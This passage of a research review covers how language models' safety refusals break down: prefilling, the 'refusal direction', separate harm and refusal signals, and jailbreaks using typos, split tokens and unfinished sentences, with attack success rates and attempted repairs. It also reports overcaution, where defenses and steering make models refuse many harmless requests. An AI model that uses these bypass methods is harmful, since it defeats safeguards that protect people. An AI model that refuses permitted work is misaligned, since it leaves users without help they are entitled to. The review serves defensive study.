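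Zhang and colleagues also restored refusals without any training, by reinserting the chat template's start-of-reply markers in the middle of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. In open models, a simple classifier that read the internal activations at these markers caught almost every harmful answer up to 2,500 tokens long. These models still carried the information that the text was harmful while they continued it, which suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes, and that refusal seems to depend heavily on being at the start of a reply.

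Even so, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes genuinely deep alignment as an open challenge.

### Moving the decision ahead of the reply

*ShallowDefend*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Davis, starts from the idea that if a few early tokens determine the rest of an answer, developers can use those tokens for an explicit decision. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a label, "comply" or "refuse", and only then the reply. During training, a program rewards the model when the label in the last turn is correct for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless. A second version uses a judge model to score the reply and also allows the label "safe redirect".

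The team tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on conversations that spread a harmful request over several messages. With the first version of the training, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3. With only the instructions to assess and decide, and no training, the shares were 66.3% and 71.8%. Attacks written by people remained harder to stop. After training, 58.5% of Llama's replies to them and 75.2% of Qwen3's were safe. None of these tests used misspelled or meaningless-looking prompts, so it is uncertain whether the training helps against those.

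To test whether the label controls the reply, the team replaced it with "refuse" or "comply". Untrained models always gave safe replies with "refuse" but became far less safe with "comply". The trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones even with "comply", so the training had changed the reply as well as the label. Removing the label from the format reduced safety more than removing the assessment. On the human-written attacks, the version without a label was less safe than the original Llama model.

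The effect of training, measured by per-token divergence between the trained and untrained models, was spread over the assessment, peaked near the label and faded during the reply, so the later words remained a weak point. When the team set the label to "refuse" and then prefilled the start of a harmful reply, a few tokens removed most of the protection in the untrained models. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually, but the trained Qwen3 model did little better than its untrained version once the harmful text was longer.

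The method also makes models refuse more harmless requests. On one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3. On a second set, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen3, so both models refused more than half of the requests they should have answered, though *ShallowDefend* describes the loss of helpfulness as modest.

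## Recognizing harm and refusing are separate inside the model

Zhang and colleagues' classifier could still detect harm in the activations of open models while they were writing harmful answers. So to refuse a dangerous request, a model must at least understand what the user wants, represent the request internally as harmful, and turn that representation into a refusal. A typo or an odd sentence form could interfere with any of these, and each failure would leave different traces.

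If a model doesn't understand a request, its reply will be wrong or off topic. If it understands the request but doesn't represent it as harmful, the answer may be useful, the internal signs of harm will be weak, and the model should answer "no" when asked whether the request could do damage. If it represents the harm but fails to refuse, the answer may be just as useful, but a monitoring program can still find the internal signs of harm. Researchers have to look inside the model to distinguish a failure to recognize harm from a failure to refuse, because the answer can be the same in both cases.

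### Tools for looking inside

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each token's activations also depend on the tokens before it, so the activations at the end of a prompt can contain information about the whole request.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies harm, such as certain words.

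**Activation patching** tests whether specific activations affect a model's output. Researchers run the model on a request it refuses and on one it answers, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. They usually measure only a single output token, which does not represent a whole refusal well. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a fast approximation of patching on Gemma-2-2B. By itself, the approximation often picked out irrelevant features related to creativity or programming syntax.

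**Steering** means adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations or removing it from them. If this changes the model's behaviour, the direction can control that behaviour. But ordinary prompts may never move the activations that way, and the experiment doesn't show what the direction means.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that compresses and reconstructs the model's activations while keeping most of its own units inactive on any given input (*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, 2025). Each unit is a feature, and many respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of ovens. Researchers can switch features off to test what they do. But the reconstruction is never perfect, and another language model usually labels the features and can get them wrong.

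### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied steering to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

*r* = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

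They did this at every layer and for every chat template token after the user's text, which gave many candidate directions. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing little else.

To remove the direction from an activation *x*, they subtracted the part of *x* that lies along it:

new *x* = *x* − (*x* · *u*) *u*

Here *u* is *r* scaled to length 1, and *x* · *u* measures how strongly the direction is present in *x*. If each token had only two numbers, the harmful requests might average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the direction lies along the first number, and removing it turns (6, 3) into (0, 3).

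Without the direction, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests and gave unsafe answers. When the team added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly affected the models' abilities. In the largest model of each family, the score on a general knowledge test changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, so understanding doesn't depend on this direction.

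The control was incomplete in some models. On another set of 159 harmful requests, removal raised the success rate for Qwen 72B from 8.5% to 78.0%. For Llama-2 70B, the rate rose from zero to only 4.4% when the model had its default standing instructions, which include safety rules. Without those instructions, it reached 62.9%.

Arditi and colleagues also admit that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does. Because they found it by comparing harmful with harmless requests, it could equally represent harm or danger.

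### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied that ambiguity in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template. The useful cases were the models' mistakes, in which they had answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones, because whether a request was harmful then differed from whether the model refused it.

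At the last token of the request, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it answered mostly resembled those of harmful requests it refused. At the last template token, they resembled those of harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The model therefore seems to represent harm most clearly at the end of the request and the decision to refuse most clearly at the end of the template.

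The template tokens seem to matter for refusal too. When Zhao and colleagues left out the ones that follow the request, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. Yeo and colleagues also saw refusals fall when they removed these tokens for the models they studied, but they attribute this to the unfamiliar format and not necessarily to missing refusal features. They did confirm that the refusal features were most active at these tokens.

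Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the two positions. In Llama-2, the directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the refusal rate reached at most 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

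Since both directions could cause refusals, the team needed a test to tell them apart. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a question about baking bread, the right answer is "No". Adding a direction that makes the request seem harmful should change that answer to "Certainly", while adding one that only makes negative replies more likely should leave it unchanged. The harmfulness direction did change the answer, and the refusal direction generally did not. With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

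This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because the intervention changed the model's own judgment. It also helps explain what jailbreaks do. Optimized suffixes and role-play templates generally lowered the refusal score, often while the harm score stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harm score as well, so the model treated the request as harmless.

Zhao and colleagues then used the harm score as a detector. It flagged 91% to 100% of the requests that had succeeded with an optimized suffix, but only 42% to 75% of those that had succeeded through persuasion. For harmful requests that the models answered without any jailbreak, it flagged 94% in Llama-2, 59% in Llama-3 and 55% in Qwen2. Llama-3 and Qwen2 may therefore have failed to recognize the harm in more than 40% of these requests, unless the score was too crude to detect it.

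### How harm features feed refusal features

Yeo and colleagues looked for the link between the two representations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the sparse autoencoder features closest to the refusal direction at each layer and used approximate patching to select those with the largest effect on refusal. They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and violence. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, which they called refusal features. They called the rest harm features because those varied with the kind of harm.

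The names are an interpretation, but experiments support them. Reversing the shared features produced more harmful answers in every category than reversing the category-specific ones. In Llama, reversing only the category-specific features had little effect on whether the model refused.

To test whether the harm features drive the refusal features, the team reversed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the end of the template. The refusal features' activity fell by about half in both models. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Random sets of features 100 times as large had much smaller effects. This supports the idea that words in the request activate harm features, which activate refusal features, which then make the reply likely to open with a refusal.

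The team then studied harmful requests reworded to look innocent. GPT-4o rewrote the successful ones as plainly harmful requests, and the team analyzed only the pairs in which the model under study refused the plain version and answered the disguised one. In a separate test, the team added suffixes to otherwise unchanged requests. The table shows how much feature activity fell in each experiment.

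| Change measured | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, after reversing harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Refusal features, after reversing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Refusal features, in successful disguised requests | 73% | 40% |
| Harm features, in successful disguised requests | 49% | 10% |
| Refusal features, after adding a suffix | 72% | 35% |

In Llama, the disguise mainly weakened refusal and left the features for recognizing harm nearly intact. In Gemma, it weakened both, and the harm features changed mostly at the template tokens, where they may influence refusal directly.

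Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes that reframed the request, because optimized nonsense suffixes didn't work on either model. In one example from Gemma, a single framing word sharply reduced the refusal features, and reversing the harm features then had little further effect. This suggests that the word had already blocked much of the same route, but it is only indirect evidence about nonsense strings. Arditi and colleagues tested one nonsense string on Qwen 1.8B and found that it strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not.

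### The argument for a separate refusal failure

These experiments support an explanation of broken prompts that rests on four premises:

1. The model understands the request despite its odd form.
2. It represents the request as harmful.
3. Refusal depends on a further signal, which the harm representation normally produces.
4. The odd form can weaken that signal while leaving the harm representation in place.

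If all four hold for a prompt, the model gives a full harmful answer even though it has the information it needs to refuse.

We know that models understand damaged prompts mostly from their answers, since a model could not give a detailed and correct reply without understanding the request. Heavy damage can destroy a prompt's meaning, so researchers need to check that the model still understands it after each kind of change.

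Prefilling is a clear case where a model represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. The prefilled words come after the request, and a model reads from left to right, so they can't alter what it has already computed about the request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports probe scores for harm of 0.91 to 0.98 on prompts that four models answered after prefilling, as high as on prompts they refused. Misspelling or rewording, however, changes the request itself, so it could weaken the harm representation too.

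The idea of a further signal has the most support, from steering, the reversed question and the feature experiments. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions separate in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, most clearly in Llama's late layers.

The last premise is the least settled. Disguised wording and suffixes weakened the signal in a few small models, but none of these experiments used typos or unfinished sentences. Each kind of surface change needs its own test that measures the harm and refusal signals on the same prompts.

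### Objections

The probes may not measure harm at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for harmful requests generalized poorly to new kinds of text and did about as well as simple methods based on short word sequences. Controlled experiments showed that the probes had learned trigger words and the typical form of an instruction. On a broken prompt, such a probe might miss a misspelled trigger word although the model still represents the harm, or it might keep reacting to an intact word that no longer affects the model's decision.

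A probe can accurately detect information that the model doesn't use. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found that the harm direction detected harm very well but gave only partial control over refusal. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the models began to answer other harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed. They present this as good news for a harm detector. However, they report similar results for the refusal representation, so a model's behaviour can apparently change without much change in either measure.

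Later work also disputes that refusal has a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging over prompts. In every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 model they tested, they found groups of up to five perpendicular directions that controlled refusal, alone and in combination. Perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers, so they also searched for directions that stayed unaffected when another was removed, and found several. In Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more of these together produced more harmful answers than removing the direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) treats refusal as a region of closely related directions.

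Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a partial reconciliation. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models, covering harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B the directions typically had similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. This is because all kinds of refusal share a small core of sparse autoencoder features, while many other features are tied to a style or subject.

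In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the refusal direction of Qwen3-1.7B also split into several features. Only the feature that writes the refusal's first word had the causal effect, which fits the importance of first words. However, these refusals seem to have concerned gaps in the model's knowledge, not harmful requests.

A model could recognize harm and still fail to refuse if there is a step between the two, whether refusal depends on one direction or several. But if several contribute, a prompt could weaken refusal through one that the researchers didn't measure, so a normal score along the usual direction doesn't rule out a refusal failure.

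## Misspelled and split words

The experiments on harm and refusal signals did not test typos. Research on misspelled and split words began by counting how often such prompts drew harmful answers, without examining the model's internals.

### Random damage and many tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how well random typos could draw harmful answers from that year's commercial models. The program shuffles letters, changes capitals and replaces some characters at random, so "how to bake sourdough" might become "hOw to bkae souRdoigh". It sends the damaged request to a chatbot model, and a judge model checks whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the program damages the original request in a new way and tries again, up to *N* tries in total. The program doesn't use earlier failures to choose the next change, and it needs no access to the chatbot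 model's internals.

The team used 159 harmful requests and read every answer the judge flagged. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even when it was incomplete. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once in plain words. With damaged versions, the rate was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o's rates were 50% and 89% after the same numbers of tries. Both models are now old, and these rates don't describe current ones.

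The team compared 500 damaged versions with 500 repeats of the original to separate the effect of the damage from that of repetition. The damaged versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model. Randomness in the models' choice of words mattered less. Turning it off lowered the success rate after 10,000 tries by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

The typos that worked had nothing visible in common. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts another 100 times, the models gave harmful answers only 15% to 46% of the time on average. They conclude that the method works by adding variation, not because particular typos have special properties. But some requests were consistently harder to get harmful answers to than others, and these were mostly the same for every model (rank correlations were typically 0.6 to 0.8).

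Success grew with the number of tries roughly according to a power law:

−ln(success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

With invented values of 3 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, the success rate is 5% after one try, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. The team fitted the formula to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the rate after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the chance that one damaged version gets a harmful answer is:

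*p* = *e*^(−*α* − *η*/*T*)

Here *α* is the request's basic resistance, *η* is a random obstacle that differs from one damaged version to the next, and *T* is the randomness setting. Easy requests succeed in the first few tries, so later tries are mostly spent on hard ones and progress slows. Because the requests differed widely in difficulty, the exponent should drift as *N* grows. Biroli fitted the statistical model to at most 100 damaged versions of each request and used it to predict results for 10,000. Most of these tests added noise directly to the numbers that represent tokens inside small open models, but an appendix reports the same structure for typos.

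Both accounts describe how success grows with more tries. Neither explains why damage should make a refusal less likely in the first place.

### How splitting a word can flip the first word of the answer

Li and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks propose that the cause is a version of mismatched generalization. In their account, damage to the important words splits them into unfamiliar tokens, which the model can often still read but never learned to refuse. They tested the steps of this explanation separately on five open chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

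The logit gap is positive when the highest-scoring refusal word scores above the highest-scoring compliance word at the start of the answer. Depending on the model, 41 to 50 of 50 harmful requests had a positive gap. An automated search then inserted spaces into these requests where they lowered the gap most. This made the gap negative for 80% of these requests in Llama-3.1-8B, 84% in Qwen2.5-7B, 86% in Qwen3-4B, 92% in Mistral-7B and 100% in Gemma-3-4B.

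A search built to lower the gap should produce high rates, so random damage is a fairer test. Li and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-4B with 20 damaged versions of each request. Shuffling letters flipped the gap for 88% of the requests, replacing letters with digits for 65%, random capitals for 41%, and randomly placed spaces for only 29%. They note that many random spaces fall where one token already ends and another begins, so they don't split anything new. This fits the idea that splitting tokens is what flips the gap.

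To see how many flips led to harmful answers, the team had a judge model grade the answers to 167 flipped requests from four of the models.

| Model | Flipped requests | Harmful | Partly harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41 | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| Total | 167 | 30 | 50 | 87 |

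Li and colleagues report that 48% of the flips produced harmful content, but this figure includes partial answers. The judge rated only 18% of the answers as fulfilling the request. The judge also saw at most 300 characters of each answer, too few to show whether a long set of instructions was complete.

The models might have given some of the harmful answers even without the added spaces. In a separate test, Mistral-7B complied with 48 of 100 undamaged requests, although its gap had been positive for all 50 requests in the splitting experiment. A positive gap is therefore weak evidence that Mistral would have refused. The gap was a better guide for Llama-3.1-8B. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one has the higher gap 98% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B the figure is 66%, compared with 50% by chance.

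### Where the refusal signal fails

Each layer of a model adds to the activations it receives, so Li and colleagues could estimate how much each layer raised or lowered the gap. In Qwen3-4B, most layers pushed toward compliance, but a few near the end pushed toward refusal strongly enough to outweigh them. The last layer alone added 53 points. In all five models, the layers that favoured refusal were in roughly the last 30% of the network. These estimates account for only 65% to 87% of the total gap because they leave out interactions between layers.

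The team then used activation patching to find out where splitting does its damage. They copied activations from a run on the intact request into a run on the split one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the gap came back:

restored share = (patched gap − split gap) / (intact gap − split gap)

If the gap is +10 for the intact request, −2 for the split one and +4 for the patched one, the restored share is 6/12, or one half. The team credited each layer with the improvement over the layer before it.

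The layer with the largest contribution was layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B (38%), layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (23%) and layer 9 of 32 in Mistral-7B (20%). With only 20 requests per model, these figures are uncertain by 16 to 21 percentage points either way. Li and colleagues describe the disruption as localized to the late layers, but in four of the five models the layer with the largest contribution came before the last 30% of layers. A more cautious reading is that the late layers produce most of the refusal signal, while much of the disruption starts in earlier layers and carries forward to them.

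### Other explanations for the flip

Unfamiliar tokens might weaken any signal in a language model, whether or not the model has had safety training. Li and colleagues reply that the base models' logit gaps were small, so later training must have created the strong signal that splitting removes. But they measured those gaps on intact requests, so the result doesn't show whether splitting words also reduces the information about harm that reaches the rest of the model.

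Splitting important words with spaces moved the gap 2.2 times as much as adding unusual characters beside them. The team tested this on only one model, Qwen3-4B, using eight kinds of change that involved unusual characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's scripts. These changes added tokens next to the important words but left the words whole. They moved the gap by 0.48 points on average, compared with 1.07 for inserted spaces.

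Damaging any word, even a neutral one, might also be enough. If a model is trained to refuse baking questions, "sourdough" is an important word in a request for cheap sourdough recipes, and "cheap" is a neutral one. Li and colleagues had another model mark important and neutral words in 200 harmful requests, then damaged one word per try, with up to 200 tries. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one answer without a refusal phrase.

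| Model | Important word damaged | Neutral word damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4% | 12.1% |

On a keyword measure, damaging important words worked better than damaging neutral ones on all six models, by 16 to 28 percentage points. When a judge model assessed the content instead, important words kept their advantage on only four models. Mistral-7B showed no difference, and damaging neutral words worked slightly better on Qwen2.5-72B, the only large model in the study. Damaging an important word clearly makes a stock refusal less likely, but the evidence that it produces more harmful content is weaker and comes entirely from small models.

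The proposed explanation is that safety training lacks damaged text. The team searched 30,000 public examples (from PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) and found no deliberately damaged prompts. But the detector caught only about half of the test prompts with six added spaces, and the team's printed example of a flipped gap needed only eight added spaces. These collections could therefore contain lightly split prompts. The five models' own training data are private and may differ from these collections.

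### Do the models understand the split words?

If a model can't read a damaged request, its failure to refuse says little about its safety training. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 split safety-related words and asked what they referred to. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 60% of the words, Llama-3.1-8B 45%, Mistral-7B 40%, Qwen3-4B 35% and Gemma-3-4B 30%. The team takes this as evidence of substantial understanding, but it also means that four of the five models missed more than half of the words. Gemma, the model with the lowest score, was also the one whose gap flipped every time. (A whole request gives more context than a single word, so the models may do better on real prompts.)

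Models that reason in writing before they answer provide similar evidence. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 5.5% of 200 damaged requests with its reasoning mode off and 1.5% with it on. With reasoning on, nearly all of its refusals came after it had written out the damaged words correctly and noted the danger. Without reasoning, it often failed to recognize what the request was about. An instruction to analyze the request before answering raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate on damaged prompts from 36% to 62% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 70% to 64%.

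If spelling a word out restores the refusal, the model probably hadn't fully recognized the harm before that. Some of these cases may therefore be failures to recognize harm rather than failures to refuse after recognizing it. Li and colleagues didn't measure the models' internal harm signals, which would be the direct way to find out.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

If missing examples cause the problem, adding them should fix it. Li and colleagues built new safety training sets in which half of the harmful prompts had the same kinds of damage as the attacks. They compared supervised training, which teaches the model to write a given refusal, with preference training, which makes a refusal more likely relative to a harmful answer to the same prompt.

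The table compares the two methods with the original models, using the same amount of training throughout. The attack figures are the share of 200 requests that drew at least a partly harmful answer within 200 tries, each using a damaged version of the request. The refusal figures are the share of 250 harmless requests that the model declined.

| Model | Attack success: original | Preference | Supervised | Harmless refused: original | Preference | Supervised |
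|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 66.8% |

Preference training barely changed the refusal rate for harmless requests, but it didn't reliably stop the attacks. Mistral-7B seemed to improve, but when the team repeated its training four times with fewer examples and different random starting points, attack success ranged from 20% to 37%, and one run was slightly worse than the original model.

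Li and colleagues say that supervised training closed the gap in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The attack figures support this for Llama and Gemma, although after training these models refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Attack success on Mistral fell by only 4.5 points. However, the space-inserting search now flipped 22% of harmful requests to Mistral, down from 94%, and 4% of the harmless requests that it refused, down from 95.5%. Mistral's refusals had apparently become harder to reverse, whether or not the request was dangerous.

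The team concludes that damaged training examples are necessary but not sufficient for a repair. The results don't show that they are necessary. When the team trained Llama on clean prompts only, refusals of harmless requests rose to 67.6%, and the search lost almost as much of its effect as it did after training on damaged prompts. Supervised training may therefore have worked mostly by making the model more likely to refuse in general. Qwen3-4B is a possible exception. After training, the search flipped fewer harmful requests and about as many harmless ones, but the difference could be due to chance, and attack success hardly changed.

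All of this training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so more extensive training might do better. Differences of a few points in the table also mean little, because attack success ranged from 24% to 32% to 42% when three judge models graded the same 50 answers from a preference-trained Llama. With all three judges, however, supervised training reduced harmful answers much more than preference training did.

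A separate filter worked better than either kind of training. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, checked each prompt before it reached the chat model. Attack success fell from 37% to 10% for Llama and from 35% to 7% for Mistral, while refusals of harmless requests rose by less than one percentage point. The filter flagged about 95% of its inputs, nearly all of which were damaged harmful requests. So the damaged text usually still contained enough information for a model of similar size to identify it as harmful.

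### The same text cut into different tokens

Adding a space changes both the text and its tokens. Zheng and colleagues changed only how the text was split into tokens, which isolates the effect of the tokens.

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, tested unusual splits of harmful requests. They first used 15 multiple-choice questions to check that three small open models still understood text split in unusual ways. Accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved further from the normal one. For one harmful request, they then sampled random splits at each distance and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT judge. The normal split tended to get the lowest scores. For the Llama model, scores rose as the splits became more unusual and then fell again. Geh and colleagues attribute the fall to the request gradually losing its meaning. Mismatched generalization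 predicts this pattern.

A search for the splits most likely to produce an agreeable opening had a larger effect. On one standard set of requests, the average score rose from about 0.02 in all three models to 0.28 for Llama 3, 0.21 for OLMo 2 and 0.15 for Gemma 2. These averages are still low, so most answers were either refusals or of little use. Since the text never changed, the increase must come from how it was split into tokens. Inserted spaces also change the text, so this is clearer evidence that tokenization alone can weaken refusal.

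The same splits also raised the share of requests that an earlier version of Llama Guard missed, from 3.3% with normal splits to 16.2%. Geh and colleagues had chosen the splits to affect the chat model, not the filter.

Users of commercial chatbots generally can't choose how their words are split into tokens, because they send text and the company's software splits it. An operator who receives tokens directly can remove nearly all unusual splits by turning the tokens back into text and splitting it again. Some can remain because some vocabularies contain several tokens for the same string. The results matter for chatbots mainly for what they suggest about real typos. Like the base model, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B that Zheng and colleagues tested could hardly tell an odd split from a real misspelling (56% correct, where guessing gives 50%).

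*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* attributes differences in robustness between languages partly to how finely a tokenizer splits each language. It also reports that stronger models are not necessarily more robust to unusual splits. Li and colleagues tested only English, so their flip rates may not hold for other languages.

Training a model on varied splits can make it less sensitive to how text is split. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, trained small models on text that they split at random, so that "revolution" might be one token one time and "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" another. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on normal splits lost 29.8% of its accuracy on randomly split test questions. After training on random splits, its accuracy stayed almost constant as the number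 of splits increased, and it did no worse on normal text. Sampling all splits evenly worked better than favouring certain splits, which protected the model against random splits but much less against splits that a search had selected to cause errors.

In their attempted repair, Li and colleagues damaged only the harmful prompts in their training sets and always paired them with a refusal, so a model could learn to treat the damage itself as a reason to refuse. Steger and colleagues instead used unusual splits in ordinary tasks, where the right answer stayed the same however the text was split. That might teach a model to ignore the splits and respond to the meaning, as a selective repair would need to, but they tested it on word puzzles and general knowledge questions, not on harmful requests.

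## Unfinished sentences and trailing spaces

Splitting a word makes a request harder for a model to read, but an unfinished sentence or a trailing space leaves every word intact, so it should not hide what the user wants. Both end the input where ordinary text usually continues in a particular way, and rarely with a refusal.

### Why some endings call for more text

"A good sourdough loaf needs" would almost always be followed by an ingredient or a step in the documents a base model learns from, and rarely by a refusal. An unfinished harmful sentence therefore creates a conflict between the model's learned tendency to continue text and its training to refuse, which is the simplest form of the competing objectives hypothesis.

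Lyu and colleagues call this tendency autoregressive consistency. By their definition, a model has it for a set of texts if, for any small number ε, each text has a point after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Computer code comes close, because its syntax leaves few choices. The researchers measured much lower probabilities, about 0.5, in ordinary replies, but they argue that this is high for prose, where many words could continue a sentence equally well.

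These measurements concern replies that have already begun. An unfinished prompt can only work the same way if the habit carries over from the user's text into the reply, which depends partly on the chat template that separates the two.

### The same requests, finished and unfinished

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi of the South Korean university KAIST compared complete harmful questions with unfinished versions of them. They replaced each question mark with a comma and added one of nine kinds of sentence opening. They tested six open models: two sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and the chat and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They report 210 questions in six categories of 30, which would total only 180. Their appendix lists seven categories, which would give 210.

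A judge model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 1, and the team counted every score above 0 as a success. This threshold is very low because, under the judge's instructions, an answer with no harmful content can score up to 0.2. The team also tried higher thresholds.

| Score needed for a success | Complete questions | Unfinished versions |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 26.4% | 38.4% |
| Above 0.2 | 22.5% | 35.6% |
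| Above 0.5 | 13.8% | 25.0% |
| Above 0.8 | 9.2% | 17.5% |

The low bar raises both rates but doesn't explain the difference between them, since unfinished versions still succeeded almost twice as often as complete questions under a stricter bar. Human raters judged 24.8% of the Llama chat model's answers to complete questions harmful, compared with 47.1% of its answers to unfinished versions with one kind of opening. On a second set of 200 requests, the same model's rates were 59.0% and 75.1%.

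The base version of Llama usually wrote nothing after a complete question, so its 0% success rate on those questions doesn't mean that it refused.

Openings that started to describe a method or a numbered procedure drew the largest number of harmful answers, and those that announced a hypothetical case or a correction drew fewer than the complete questions did. The other five kinds of opening started a sequence, gave an example, expressed agreement, named a tool or cited a source.

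The team hypothesizes that an opening works best when a refusal would sound wrong after it. A sentence that has started to name a method can't easily turn into a refusal the way a correction can. But grammar can't be the whole reason, because an opening that starts a sequence also leaves room for a refusal, and this was the kind that nearly doubled Llama's rate in the human ratings. What usually follows an opening in ordinary text probably matters more than what the grammar allows. Measuring how likely a base model is to refuse after each opening could test this.

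### How much depends on the chat template

The main results seem to come from runs without a chat template, where even a chat model receives bare text and may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. In one printed example, Qwen3-32B received a complete question and added another sentence in the user's voice.

The team repeated the comparison with a template on two models.

| Model | Chat template | Complete questions | Unfinished versions |
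|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 42.4% | 65.5% |

For Llama, the template reduced the difference from 25 percentage points to 1.5, which could easily be chance with 210 questions. For Qwen3-4B, the template raised both rates and widened the difference from 8 points to 23. The team concludes that the weakness persists when the template presents the unfinished sentence as an ordinary user's message, but only the Qwen result clearly supports this.

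The paper also reports very low average harm scores for unfinished prompts sent to two older commercial models, from 0.052 to 0.095 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.017 to 0.041 for GPT-4o, depending on the opening. Without scores for the complete questions, these averages can't show that leaving the sentence unfinished made any difference.

### Refusal after the sentence ends

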